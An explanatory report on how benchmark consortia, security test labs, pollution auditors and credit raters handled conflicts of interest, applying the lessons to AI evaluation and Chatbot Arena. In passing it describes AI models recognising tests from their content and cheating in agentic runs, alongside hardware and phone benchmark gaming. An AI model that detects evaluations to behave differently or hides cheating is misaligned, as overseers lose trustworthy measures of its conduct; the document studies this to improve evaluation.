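Both consortia charge their members annual dues. The TPC also charges a fee for each result, while SPEC publishes members' results for free and charges non-members. Most of the money therefore comes from companies with products to test, which also cast most of the votes.

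The TPC's *Bylaws of the Transaction Processing Performance Council* (2023) give each full member one seat on the board of directors, which rules on challenges. Universities, governments, consultants and businesses that do not sell computer products may join as associates, who can attend meetings but not vote. Most decisions need two-thirds of the votes, but a simple majority can find that a result broke the rules or revoke an auditor's certification, so the companies under test can remove their own auditors.

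TPC members elect the seven people on the Technical Advisory Board, who may vote even when their own company is involved in a dispute. If the accuser and the accused both have seats, their votes may cancel out, but if only one does, the other is at a disadvantage. The TPC also keeps its meetings confidential, so outsiders cannot easily judge whether it decided a challenge fairly.

SPEC gives non-profit organisations a little more influence. They pay reduced dues and can't vote in general elections, but they can earn a vote on the committee that runs a benchmark. The recommended minimum contribution is 48 hours of work a month. Seats on the steering committee are open only to full members and require the equivalent of at least one full-time engineer. Few customers are likely to commit that much staff time to benchmarks.

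A SPEC committee needs more than two-thirds of the votes to reject a result, unless it has chosen to decide by simple majority. With 15 members voting, rejection under the two-thirds rule takes 11 votes, so five members can block it. If the company appeals a rejection, the steering committee needs more than two-thirds of its votes to accept the result, so the burden of persuasion moves from the accusers to the company.

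Competitors are well suited to policing benchmarks in some respects, because they understand the technology and gain when a rival's inflated score comes down. But they have much less reason to ban a practice that benefits many of them. In August 1990 the TPC published a second benchmark, TPC-B, which, like TP1, left out the network and the terminals. Companies that sold servers and database software had pushed for it, arguing that it was closer to what their customers bought. Opponents warned that it would make speeds look too high and prices too low. The first system tested on TPC-B cost $4,167 per tps, about a sixth of the first TPC-A figure a year earlier, although differences between the systems may explain part of the gap.

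SPEC even permits selective publication. When it launches a benchmark, it may let companies submit their first results blind. For 24 hours, only the companies that submitted can see the results, and any of them can withdraw its own, which SPEC then deletes from its records. This is meant to encourage companies to take part, since one that scores 100 might fear ridicule if a rival scores 250. But the published results may then leave out the most embarrassing ones. AI developers who policed each other's cheating rates would probably have similar blind spots. Each would look for faults in its rivals' figures, but might not object to an easier test or a chance to withdraw bad results, since all of them could benefit.

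### The same model for AI hardware

MLCommons, an industry consortium, uses much the same approach to measure how fast hardware trains and runs AI models. Companies run its MLPerf benchmarks on their own systems, and submitters can examine and challenge each other's results before publication. Everyone in the closed division must use the same AI model, so that the results compare the hardware, while the open division allows other models. A system must also reach a set level of accuracy, for the same reason that SPEC checks its programs' output. SPEC says it set up its own machine learning committee in 2021. These benchmarks measure speed, not whether a model lies or cheats.

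### Abuses and the rules against them

The dates in the table are those of the original rules, where they are known. Several of the rules have become more detailed since.

| Abuse | Rule |
|---|---|
| Quoting a speed without the full cost | Vendors must publish the system's total price with the result (TPC, 1989) |
| Dropping requirements or hiding special settings | Every result needs a full disclosure report (TPC, 1989) |
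| Breaking the rules when nobody has the power to respond | Members can challenge a result, and the council can remove it (TPC, 1990–91) |
| Benchmarketing | Claims must follow the Fair Use policies (TPC, June 1991) |
| Benchmark specials | Clause 0.2 bans them (TPC, September 1993), and SPEC requires optimisations to help other programs too |
| Advertising a bad result before anyone has checked it | Certified auditors must approve results first (TPC, late 1993) |
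| Using toy programs that a compiler can delete | The tests consist mainly of real applications (SPEC, 1989) |
| Running different versions of a benchmark | Everyone uses the same source code and data (SPEC, 1989) |
| Getting wrong answers quickly | The benchmark checks the output (SPEC) |
| Using special settings for one or two programs | The baseline score requires common settings for each language (SPEC) |
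| Testing a machine that customers cannot buy | The system must be on sale within a set period, generally three months (SPEC) |
| Tuning products to an old suite | SPEC retires the suite and replaces its programs (from 1992) |

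## Where did consortia and commercial test labs still fail?

The rules stopped many of the tricks of the 1980s, but vendors turned to parts of a result that the rules covered only loosely, such as the price. From 1989 the TPC made vendors publish a system's full cost, and some then tried to make that cost look small.

### Slow enforcement

*New TPC Benchmarks Are on the Horizon* (Prickett Morgan, 2004) describes two ways vendors lowered their reported cost per transaction. In the early years, the price had to include the terminals, so vendors created special ones that were surprisingly cheap. Later they applied "large systems" discounts of up to 40 or 50 percent, which typical customers could rarely get. A 50 percent discount on everything halves the cost per transaction without making the machine any faster.

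Prickett Morgan listed the discounts whenever he wrote about a result, but vendors advertised a price per transaction with the discounts already deducted. In 2004 the TPC's members agreed that vendors must show the discount on each component and use the price of a single purchase. The TPC's *Press Releases* list dates the resulting pricing specification to 1 March 2005, more than 15 years after the first TPC benchmark. The delay may be partly because the members who had to approve the change were suppliers who could all use the same discounts.

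A dispute over TPC-D, a test of complex business queries, ended differently. Some vendors did parts of the work in advance, which made their systems look fast at queries that were supposed to be unplanned. The council split the benchmark into two versions, only one of which allowed this preparation, and the industry shunned that one. The council planned to randomise the queries in its next benchmark of this kind, but Prickett Morgan doubted that would be enough.

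The TPC could act within weeks when a rule was clear, but an advertisement can influence many buyers in that time. On 27 August 2009, Oracle began a campaign in *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Economist* claiming that "Sun + Oracle is Faster" than a published IBM result on TPC-C. It promised to announce its own figures on 14 October. IBM complained to the TPC, according to iTnews' *Oracle fined $11,500 over misleading ads*. The TPC reprimanded Oracle because it had no TPC result when it published the claim, according to the council's *Transaction Processing Performance Council Reprimands Oracle Corporation for Violations* (2009). The council also fined Oracle and ordered it to stop running the advertisement.

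The TPC reprimanded Oracle 33 days after the ad campaign began and fined it $10,000, according to eWeek's *Oracle Fined, Reprimanded for Unsubstantiated Benchmark Claim in Ad* (2009). Such fines were rare. The previous one was in 2005, when the TPC fined Microsoft $5,000 for unsupported claims about its database, according to a news report quoted in Slashdot's *Oracle Fined For Benchmark Claims* (2009). Fines may have been rare because members mostly obeyed the rules, or because they seldom complained about each other.

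### Products tuned to the test

It is much harder to see what a compiler is doing than to check an advertisement against a public list of results. In 2024 SPEC attached a notice to more than 2,600 results from its 2017 processor suite, according to Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks*. The testers had used versions 2022.0 to 2023.0 of Intel's compiler, mostly on servers with fourth-generation Xeon processors. SPEC ruled that the compiler used "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset" to speed up one program, xalancbmk, which converts documents from one format to another. It judged that the technique would be of little use elsewhere.

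The optimisation could raise a machine's overall integer score by 9%, according to an estimate from Phoronix cited by Tom's Hardware. This score is a geometric mean of ten programs, so a 9% gain from one program means that program ran about 2.4 times as fast (1.09¹⁰ ≈ 2.37). More than thirty years after matrix300, a vendor could still raise the average noticeably by optimising for a single program.

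ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* compares an HPE server tested with the old compiler to a Dell server with newer Intel processors, tested with a compiler without the optimisation. As expected, the Dell server was faster on nine of the ten programs, but it was clearly slower on xalancbmk. The comparison makes the problem easy to spot, but it was not possible until Intel released a compiler without the optimisation.

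SPEC added the notices only after that release. ServeTheHome suspected that somebody had found the problem much earlier and that everyone had moved on. SPEC's members review results before publication, and the disclosed settings tell them which compiler the tester used. But they would have to study the machine code to learn what the compiler did to xalancbmk. The computer makers that submitted the results may not have known either, since the compiler came from Intel. SPEC now refuses results that use the optimisation and has kept the old ones online for historical reference. By the time SPEC acted, Intel had launched its next generation of processors, so the warning came too late for many people who had bought the previous one.

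A product can also detect a benchmark and behave differently while the benchmark runs. In 2003 Nvidia faced accusations that its driver software raised its graphics cards' scores in a test called 3DMark. Ten years later, reviewers at the website AnandTech found that Samsung's Galaxy S4 phone recognized certain benchmark apps by name. The phone let its graphics chip run at 532 MHz for those apps, but only at 480 MHz for games. Reviewers soon found similar behavior in phones from other companies, and the publisher of 3DMark removed several Samsung and HTC devices from its rankings.

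The phone ran that fast during the benchmark, so checking the measurement would not have revealed the problem. A tester can catch this kind of phone by renaming the benchmark app and running it again. Renaming is less likely to work for AI models that recognise a test from its content.

### Capture by a dominant member

BAPCo, a consortium of computer companies, publishes SYSmark, which measures how quickly a PC runs office and media programs. On 21 June 2011 the chip maker AMD resigned from BAPCo and refused to endorse the new version, SYSmark 2012, objecting mainly to how BAPCo weighted the tasks. According to TechSpot's *AMD, VIA, Nvidia quit benchmark group due to Intel bias*, AMD complained that only a small number of operations affected the final score. A large part of the score depended on compressing files and recognising text in scanned pages, which AMD thought average users rarely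 did.

AMD wanted SYSmark 2012 to give graphics chips more weight, and its own products were better than Intel's at graphics. If one company's chip is 30% faster at office work and another's is 30% faster at graphics, whoever sets the weights decides which chip wins. AMD's interest in the outcome doesn't make its complaint wrong. Walton (2011), in *AMD Resigns from BAPCo Over SYSmark 2012 Concerns*, pointed out that the benchmark used Internet Explorer 8 and Firefox 3.6. Newer versions of both were already available and used the graphics chip, which would have helped AMD.

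BAPCo replied that each member had one vote, that AMD had voted for more than 80% of the development milestones, and that the consortium had supported every proposal AMD made. These figures are only partly reassuring, because AMD could have agreed with most of the milestones and still lost on the weights. AMD's case is weaker, though, if it never formally proposed different weights. AMD also alleged that BAPCo had threatened to expel it over an earlier complaint. BAPCo denied this and accused AMD of breaking a confidentiality agreement.

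VIA, a smaller chip maker, left with much the same complaint, and Nvidia left without giving a reason. Intel was then the only PC processor maker among the 11 members BAPCo named. Nobody showed that Intel had dictated the benchmark, but with its rivals gone, no other listed member had a strong interest in objecting if the weights favored Intel's chips. The confidentiality agreement also made it hard for outsiders to learn how BAPCo had chosen the weights.

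### Labs that earn money from vendors

Independent companies do much of the testing of antivirus and other security software, and they sell the results. They are the closest precedent for commercial AI evaluators. One of them, NSS Labs, had two main lines of business, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motions to Dismiss with Leave to Amend*. It ran public tests of competing products and sold the reports to customers that included the products' vendors. It also tested single products privately for their vendors, under non-disclosure agreements.

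Labs can earn money from vendors in other ways too. The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), founded in 2008, has both vendors and labs as members. Its *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2019) allows a lab to charge an entry fee for a public test. A lab may also reserve some services, including an early look at the results, access to the evidence and the chance to dispute findings, for vendors that buy consultancy. A vendor can therefore be the subject of a lab's report, a reader of it and a client of the lab.

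The security vendor CrowdStrike hired NSS Labs under a private contract in 2016 to test its Falcon product, according to Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'* (2019). CrowdStrike later ended the contract over the quality of the tests, which had treated legitimate programs such as Skype as malicious. NSS Labs then bought Falcon through a reseller and included it in a public test, although CrowdStrike had asked it to stop.

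CrowdStrike sued NSS Labs, alleging that the lab had obtained the Falcon software illegally and that the test was incomplete, and asked the court to block the report. The court refused, and NSS Labs published the report at a large security conference in February 2017. It gave Falcon a "caution" rating, as the technology site TechTarget reported.

In May 2019 the two companies reached a confidential settlement, and NSS Labs retracted the result and apologised. It said its testing had been incomplete and it had not properly configured Falcon with the prevention features turned on. If so, CrowdStrike was right to object, because a security product will do badly with its protection turned off. But the lab made this admission to settle two lawsuits, so readers cannot tell how much of it reflected the evidence and how much the cost of staying in court. Buyers had also waited more than two years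 for the correction. The earlier contract makes the lab's motives harder to judge. A suspicious reader could see the poor rating as retaliation against a lost client, although nobody has produced evidence of that.

### Legal pressure and a boycott claim

In September 2018 NSS Labs filed an antitrust suit against the vendors CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET, and against AMTSO. NSS Labs claimed that vendors had met in San Francisco in February 2017 and agreed that AMTSO would adopt a testing standard, and that they would refuse to deal with labs that did not follow it. AMTSO adopted the standard in May 2018. That month a Symantec employee emailed AMTSO's members that Symantec would not deal with a testing company that didn't follow it. NSS Labs also alleged that vendors used their licences to forbid comparative tests, much as database vendors had done with the DeWitt clause.

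NSS Labs objected mainly to having to give vendors a test plan in advance, arguing that they could cheat by tailoring their products to the threats in the test. The defendants answered that the standard was voluntary and didn't prescribe a test method. AMTSO says testing is more likely to be fair if testers and vendors communicate about the product and the method. CrowdStrike called NSS Labs a "for-profit, pay-to-play testing organization" that was trying to protect its business model.

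Both sides had a point about advance notice. At least five business days before a test starts, the lab must send out a plan describing the types of threats, the method and the scoring. The plan need not reveal the malware samples, but a vendor that knows the dates and the types of threats could still make its product more aggressive during the test. But if NSS Labs had gone over its configuration with CrowdStrike in 2017, it might have avoided the mistake it later admitted.

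The US Department of Justice also questioned, in its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2019), whether AMTSO had the "balance of interests" that a standards body needs to qualify for a special protection in antitrust law. AMTSO had conceded that vendors outnumbered testers among its members. The department pointed out that requiring, say, 70% of the votes does not guarantee agreement between groups if one group holds most of the votes. AMTSO's lawyers at Schwabe warned in *Ruling Dismisses Antitrust Claims Against AMTSO* that antitrust suits can strain the budgets of small standards bodies and discourage people from taking part.

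In August 2019 the judge dismissed the complaint but allowed NSS Labs to amend it. The lab had given no facts suggesting that AMTSO or ESET had joined a conspiracy, and ESET had voted against the standard. NSS Labs had also failed to define the relevant markets or say how much power the defendants had in them. The judge said Symantec and ESET might together make up 1% or 100% of the vendors that could hire the lab.

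The ruling concerned only what NSS Labs had written in its complaint, and did not establish that there had been no boycott. Symantec chose not to contest the conspiracy allegation at that stage. NSS Labs filed an amended complaint on 31 August, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant AMTSO's Motion for Attorney's Fees* (2020), but dropped the case on 3 December, before any court had weighed the evidence. The lab said AMTSO had become fairer and more balanced. An AMTSO board member called the suit "disruptive, expensive, and without merit", but the court refused to make NSS Labs pay AMTSO's legal fees.

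By then NSS Labs had changed what it published. TechTarget's *NSS Labs drops antitrust suit against AMTSO, Symantec and ESET* reports that the lab hid the names of low-scoring vendors in its 2019 test, an approach its chief executive called "promote, not demote". A buyer who did not find a product among the named results could no longer tell whether it had done badly or had never been tested. There is no direct evidence that the lawsuits caused the change. But publishing one low score had led to two years of litigation, and a lab that also hopes to sell private tests to vendors has a further reason to avoid embarrassing them.

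### What AMTSO makes testers disclose

AMTSO is still active, and in September 2026 it adopted guidelines for testing agentic security products, according to AMTSO's *Documents*. Under version 1.2 of its general standard, the published results of a public test must include:

- how the lab funded the test;
- potential material conflicts of interest of the lab, the vendors and anyone who commissioned the test;
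- other services the lab offers that a vendor could have used;
- whether the party that commissioned the test supplied or selected the samples;
- the product versions, and how the lab obtained the products and licences;
- a method detailed enough for an experienced tester to run a similar test;
- which vendors took part in the dispute process, if the lab limited access and only some took part.

These disclosures give readers more than many AI rankings do, but leave out some of what they would most want to know. A lab must list the services that vendors could have bought, but it doesn't have to say who bought them or for how much, unless it considers the payment a material conflict. Where a lab sells the right to dispute results, paying vendors can get mistakes against them corrected, while similar mistakes against other vendors remain. The lab must disclose that access was unequal, but readers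 can't work out how much this changed the scores.

AMTSO does little to verify the tests themselves. The lab signs a statement that it has followed the standard, and AMTSO commits to finishing its compliance check within two business days of the test's completion. It also warns that confirming compliance does not assure that the results are accurate. If a lab withdraws a test from the process and never publishes it, AMTSO removes the test plan and other details from its website. This makes selective publication hard to detect, because the public cannot count the abandoned tests or see which vendors they covered.

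Vendors also have a duty not to change a product during a test with the specific intent of affecting the result, for example by adding a feature that works only in tests. Vendors that choose to become "participants" must also disclose any feature that interferes with accurate testing, such as one that reacts to file names that testers are known to use, and report any unusual difference between the product they submit and the one they sell. In return, they can audit how the lab configured their product and publish comments on the results.

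Becoming a participant costs nothing extra, but many vendors decline. AMTSO's *MRG Effitas Q2 2026 360 Degree Assessment and Certification* (2026), which covers a test that the lab MRG Effitas published in August 2026, lists only two of the eight tested vendors, Avast and Avira, as participants. Microsoft and Symantec were not participants, although their employees had helped write the standard. One test cannot show whether participation is falling, and some vendors may just want to avoid the paperwork. But a vendor that wants to hide a test-detecting feature has an obvious reason to decline, because the standard does not require non-participants to disclose such features.

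## How much does it matter who pays the evaluator?

NSS Labs earned fees from some vendors and publicly rated others, but nobody could measure how much the fees affected its ratings. That would have required comparing its results with those of independent repeat tests. Researchers have made such comparisons in pollution auditing and credit rating, where the party being assessed usually hires the assessor. Economists call this arrangement issuer-pays, after the companies that pay agencies to rate the bonds they issue.

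### The issuer-pays argument

The argument that issuer-pays produces lenient results has four premises:

1. The assessed party chooses and pays its assessor.
2. It prefers favorable findings.
3. The assessor wants repeat business.
4. Outsiders seldom detect leniency.

If all four hold, lenient assessors win clients from strict ones and rarely suffer for it, even if nobody offers a bribe or mentions leniency. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) applies the argument to AI developers, who can shop around for an evaluator.

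The first premise largely holds in AI even when the developer doesn't pay the evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues note that outside evaluations typically happen because a developer commissions or agrees to them, and that the developer controls the terms in both cases.

The second premise is weaker. A developer may want to hear privately about every fault, because faults are cheaper to fix before release. A developer that plans to publish the results has more reason to want flattering ones. But if its model is honest, it may still prefer a strict evaluator, because readers are more likely to believe a good result from one.

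How strongly the third premise applies depends on the evaluator's other income. An evaluator with hundreds of small clients can risk annoying one. But only a few companies build leading AI models, so an evaluator that depends on their fees can't easily replace a lost client.

Defenders of issuer-pays mostly dispute the fourth premise, arguing that an assessor would be foolish to risk its reputation, its main asset, for one client. Whether that is true depends on how likely anyone is to notice the assessor favoring a client.

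### When leniency pays

A simple model shows how these premises interact. For an evaluator that cares only about money, leniency pays when

r × V > d × L

where r is the amount by which a lenient report raises the chance of renewal, V is the value of the future work, d is the chance that somebody detects the leniency, and L is the evaluator's loss if that happens.

In an invented example, a lenient report raises the evaluator's chance of renewal by 30 percentage points, and the future work is worth $2 million, so the expected gain is $600,000. If the evaluator would lose $5 million when caught and the chance of detection is 5%, the expected loss is $250,000, and leniency is profitable. It stops being profitable when the chance of detection reaches 12%, or 30% for a bigger client whose future work is worth $5 million.

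Back-checks, in which someone else repeats part of the evaluator's work, raise d. Assigning evaluators at random reduces r to zero, because the client has no say in who gets the next job. The evaluator then gains nothing by being lenient, even if nobody checks the work.

The model assumes that leniency is all or nothing, but an evaluator can also make a result slightly more favorable, which is much harder to detect. It also assumes that being caught hurts the evaluator. If only other developers find out, a reputation for leniency may attract business, so the harm has to come from readers, regulators or courts.

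### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on changing these incentives comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, whose High Court introduced pollution audits in 1996. Factories that could pollute heavily had to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured emissions and reported to the state regulator. The rules included some safeguards. For example, a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably skipping measurements.

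Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator. They took 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly placed about half of them under a new system, while the rest continued to choose and pay their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
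- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

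Near the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked plants under the old system, without warning their auditors. The table compares the share of readings within the legal limit in the auditors' reports and in the back-checks. The figures are rounded and cover all the main pollutants.

| | Auditors' reports | Back-checks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
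| New system | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The new system therefore removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. Under the old system, auditors often reported figures just inside the limit. For particulate matter (soot and dust), 73% of their readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks. The auditors had apparently made up figures low enough to pass but not so low that they would attract attention. Under the new system the share was 39%, well above the 14% in the back-checks, so some false reporting continued.

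Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was less likely to report compliance under the new one. The improvement therefore can't have come from more honest firms joining the experiment. This is strong evidence that the incentives caused much of the false reporting.

Plants also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports a 28% cut. The average is sensitive to a few very dirty plants under the old system. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings roughly halves the effect, although the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

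The dirtiest plants made almost all of the cuts in pollution, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This is consistent with how the regulator enforced the limit. It threatened to close plants, or cut off their power or water, in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Accurate reports changed behavior mainly where somebody was likely to act on them, and the same is probably true of reports on AI models.

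The experiment can't show how much each part of the new system contributed, because plants received the parts as a package and there were too few plants to test the parts separately. Two findings suggest that accuracy pay and back-checks each helped. When accuracy pay began, reported pollution at plants under the new system jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to the trend. Auditors who had recently had a back-check at a plant under the old system also became more accurate at other plants under that system. This evidence is weaker than the main results because the researchers did not randomise either change.

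The parts also probably depend on each other. Without back-checks, an auditor could pocket a higher fee or pass some of it back to the plant. With back-checks alone, plants could still look for a lenient auditor, and with random assignment at the old price, auditors could not afford to take the measurements. An AI scheme that copied only the central pool would probably not reproduce the Gujarat results.

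Gujarat introduced random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015, and according to 3ie, a nonprofit that supported the study, the state's new guidelines also require checks on auditors' work. Duflo and colleagues warn that the benefits might shrink over time, for instance if the people checking the auditors' work began to collude with them.

An AI evaluation is easier to back-check than a factory audit in one respect, because a tester can rerun the same model version under the same settings, while a factory's emissions change from day to day. But the law specified which pollutants Gujarat's auditors had to measure and what the limits were, whereas an AI evaluator usually chooses its own scenarios. Repeating those scenarios could catch lenient grading, but it wouldn't reveal that they were too easy.

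### Does reputation keep assessors honest?

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues also measured the accuracy of 17 audit firms that plants had hired under the old system (*What Does Reputation Buy?*, 2013). Fifteen under-reported pollution on average, seven of them by a statistically significant amount. But a few firms were fairly accurate and had stayed in business. A firm at the 75th percentile of accuracy even charged about 12% more than one at the 25th, although with so few firms this difference could be due to chance.

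Plants that hired the more accurate firms also faced fewer costly penalties, about 22% fewer for the same difference in accuracy. The researchers' best explanation is that cleaner plants hired trusted auditors to prove their compliance to the regulator, whose head said the board could tell good auditors from bad ones. Reputation therefore kept a few honest firms in business, but most plants still hired auditors who under-reported. An honest AI developer could likewise benefit from hiring a strict evaluator, but only if the people who read the evaluation know which evaluators are strict.

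A study of credit ratings for 537 companies from 2003 to 2015 is more favorable to the reputation argument. Penn State's *For credit rating agencies, reputation matters* reports that agencies were more accurate and timely when they rated riskier companies. If one of these companies goes bankrupt soon after receiving a good rating, the mistake is easy to see. Sam Bonsall, one of the researchers, concluded that agencies take more care where their reputation is at risk.

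This supports the claim that reputation can restrain a paid assessor, but it also suggests that reputation is a weaker restraint where errors are harder to see. A bankruptcy is public and happens on a known date, whereas successful cheating by an AI agent usually stays hidden, so an evaluator that missed it risks much less damage to its reputation.

### Credit ratings and rating shopping

The rating agency Moody's began charging bond issuers for its ratings in 1970, while its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds from 1971 to 1978. Moody's ratings were higher at first. After S&P began to charge issuers, its ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, and the difference disappeared. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds whose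 issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating.

Higher ratings can still be accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examines the same period and finds that issuer-paid ratings became more accurate and timely predictors of default relative to investor-paid ratings. An issuer that hires an agency may give it private information, so the higher ratings could partly reflect better information. This could explain a rise in ratings for weaker companies, whose finances are harder to judge from outside, but it explains less well why larger fees should matter. Both bias and better information may have raised ratings. A developer that hires an evaluator may also show it unreleased models and internal records, so ending the commercial relationship could make the evaluation less biased but also less informed.

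The worst failures involved securities built from pools of mortgages. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that could not get the top rating from one agency would try another, a practice known as rating shopping, according to Kalkar and colleagues. Securities backed by risky mortgages received top ratings and then lost much of their value when the housing market collapsed. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Griffin and Tang, which found that the team monitoring existing ratings at one agency judged these complex securities more accurately than the business-oriented team that assigned ratings. The difference between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades, so the agency apparently had the knowledge to rate the securities more accurately.

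Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that shopping inflated ratings but doubts that removing the incentive would make them accurate. He argues that S&P kept making errors in 2007–09 even when it had no fees to win, and he blames a lack of skill. He may be right about part of the problem, since an AI evaluator with no financial ties can still write a bad test.

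Shopping for evaluators can mislead readers even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose a model cheats in 10% of runs, and three unbiased evaluators are each equally likely to measure 8%, 10% or 12%. If the developer publishes only the lowest result, the published figure will average about 8.7%.

More competition between assessors can make matters worse. *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?* (Mählmann, 2011) cites research by Becker and Milbourn showing that Moody's and S&P became less accurate and pandered more to issuers as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share. In the leniency model, an extra competitor gives the client another assessor to switch to, which raises r. A growing number of AI evaluators could have the same effect if developers choose among them.

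Charging investors instead does not reliably solve the problem. *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) compared three issuer-paid agencies with Egan-Jones, which is paid by investors. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate.

Investors can have reasons to want high ratings. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Some investors must hold more capital against poorly rated bonds, so an upgrade lets them earn the higher yield without holding the extra capital. US regulators raised a similar concern in 2013, when they sanctioned Egan-Jones over misstatements in its registration application, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018). A bank that has already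 decided to use an AI model and needs a favorable evaluation to satisfy its compliance department would be in much the same position.

Adding a second assessor paid by someone else seems to help. *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality* (Xia, 2014) found that S&P's ratings became more responsive to credit risk once Egan-Jones began to cover the same company. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Managerial Information Disclosure* (Li, 2025) found that managers volunteered more bad news after Egan-Jones started rating their companies. Both findings fit the leniency model, since a rival's rating makes an inflated rating easier to spot. But Egan-Jones could rate a company from public information, while an outsider often can't test an AI model before its release without the developer's permission.

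### Selling other services to the client

Assessors can also earn money by selling other services to the companies they assess. Gujarat's pollution auditors worked as environmental consultants too. In 2010, 44% of the plants under the old system hired a consultant, and paid about 34,000 rupees on average, more than they paid for an audit. An auditor might well go easy on a plant to win this work. Yet the more accurate auditors seemed to earn more from consulting as well, although the estimate is again imprecise.

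Evidence from credit ratings suggests that payment does matter. *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest* (Baghai and Becker, 2018) found that agencies gave higher ratings to issuers that also paid them for other services. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and the later Dodd-Frank Act restrict the other services that auditors and rating agencies may sell to the companies they assess.

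In the leniency model, these sales add to V, the value of future work. Suppose a developer pays an evaluator $100,000 for a test and $1 million a year for security software. A reader who knows only the price of the test would greatly underestimate what a harsh report could cost the evaluator. Gray Swan could face this conflict even if it pays for its public tests itself.

### Bias without intent

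In the leniency model, evaluators weigh gains against losses, but people can also favor a client without noticing. Duflo and colleagues cite two articles in which Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and others argue that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Don Moore, who worked on the second article, developed the idea with other colleagues in 2006, describing a gradual process of moral seduction in which each small judgment in the client's favor seems reasonable to an auditor who has come to see matters from the client's side.

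Behavioral evaluation leaves plenty of room for this. Suppose a model completes 1,000 runs, of which 40 are clear cheating and 60 are doubtful. A grader who counts half of the doubtful runs as cheating reports a rate of 7%, while one who counts a third of them reports 6%. Both could defend every decision. If rival models have similar scores, a difference of one percentage point could change their ranking.

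The Gujarat results show that auditors with close ties to their clients can still respond strongly to better incentives. But making up a pollution reading is deliberate, so the experiment offers little evidence about how to correct an honest grader's unconscious bias. The threat of a fine may not help a grader who does not believe anything is wrong. Hiding which model produced each record would probably help more, although a grader who has read thousands of records may recognise a client's model by its style.

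## How have AI leaderboards and benchmarks been bent by commercial ties?

Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks AI models by visitors' votes. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started the project in 2023, and developers and journalists soon treated its leaderboard as the standard ranking of chatbots. Because visitors do the grading, the site's operators can't go easy on a client the way a pollution auditor can. But they decide which models take part, how often each one appears, and which scores the public sees.

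The site turns votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength, π, and estimates the chance that A beats B as π_A / (π_A + π_B). The site can therefore compare two models that voters have never compared directly, using their results against the same opponents. Scores use a scale like that of chess ratings, on which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes and a 10-point lead about 51%.

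### Private tests before a launch

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) analysed two million of these contests, or "battles", involving 243 models from 42 developers. The researchers also collected 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025 to find models that developers were testing under false names. Meta had 27 such variants on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10. Meta had another 16 on the site's image leaderboard. The researchers found no academic lab testing in private. Developers could see how each variant scored and then publish the best one.

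Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard. They began asking questions after one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in too few battles. They disclosed this. The site's operator, then called LMArena, did not dispute the count of 27 in its reply.

LMArena did dispute the claim that a hidden policy favored large companies. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, it said that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. The rules were public by April 2024, when Willison (2024) quoted them. But LMArena also promised that a future version of the rules would explicitly allow several variants per developer, so a small lab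 could easily have read the old rules without realizing that it could enter 27 variants.

### The best of 27

Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good variants and publishes the highest score. Each score includes a random error, because it depends on who happens to vote and what they ask. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the largest of the 27 is about two standard errors above zero on average, so the published score is too high by that amount even though every vote is genuine. A developer that tested only one variant would get a score at least that far above the truth about 2% of the time.

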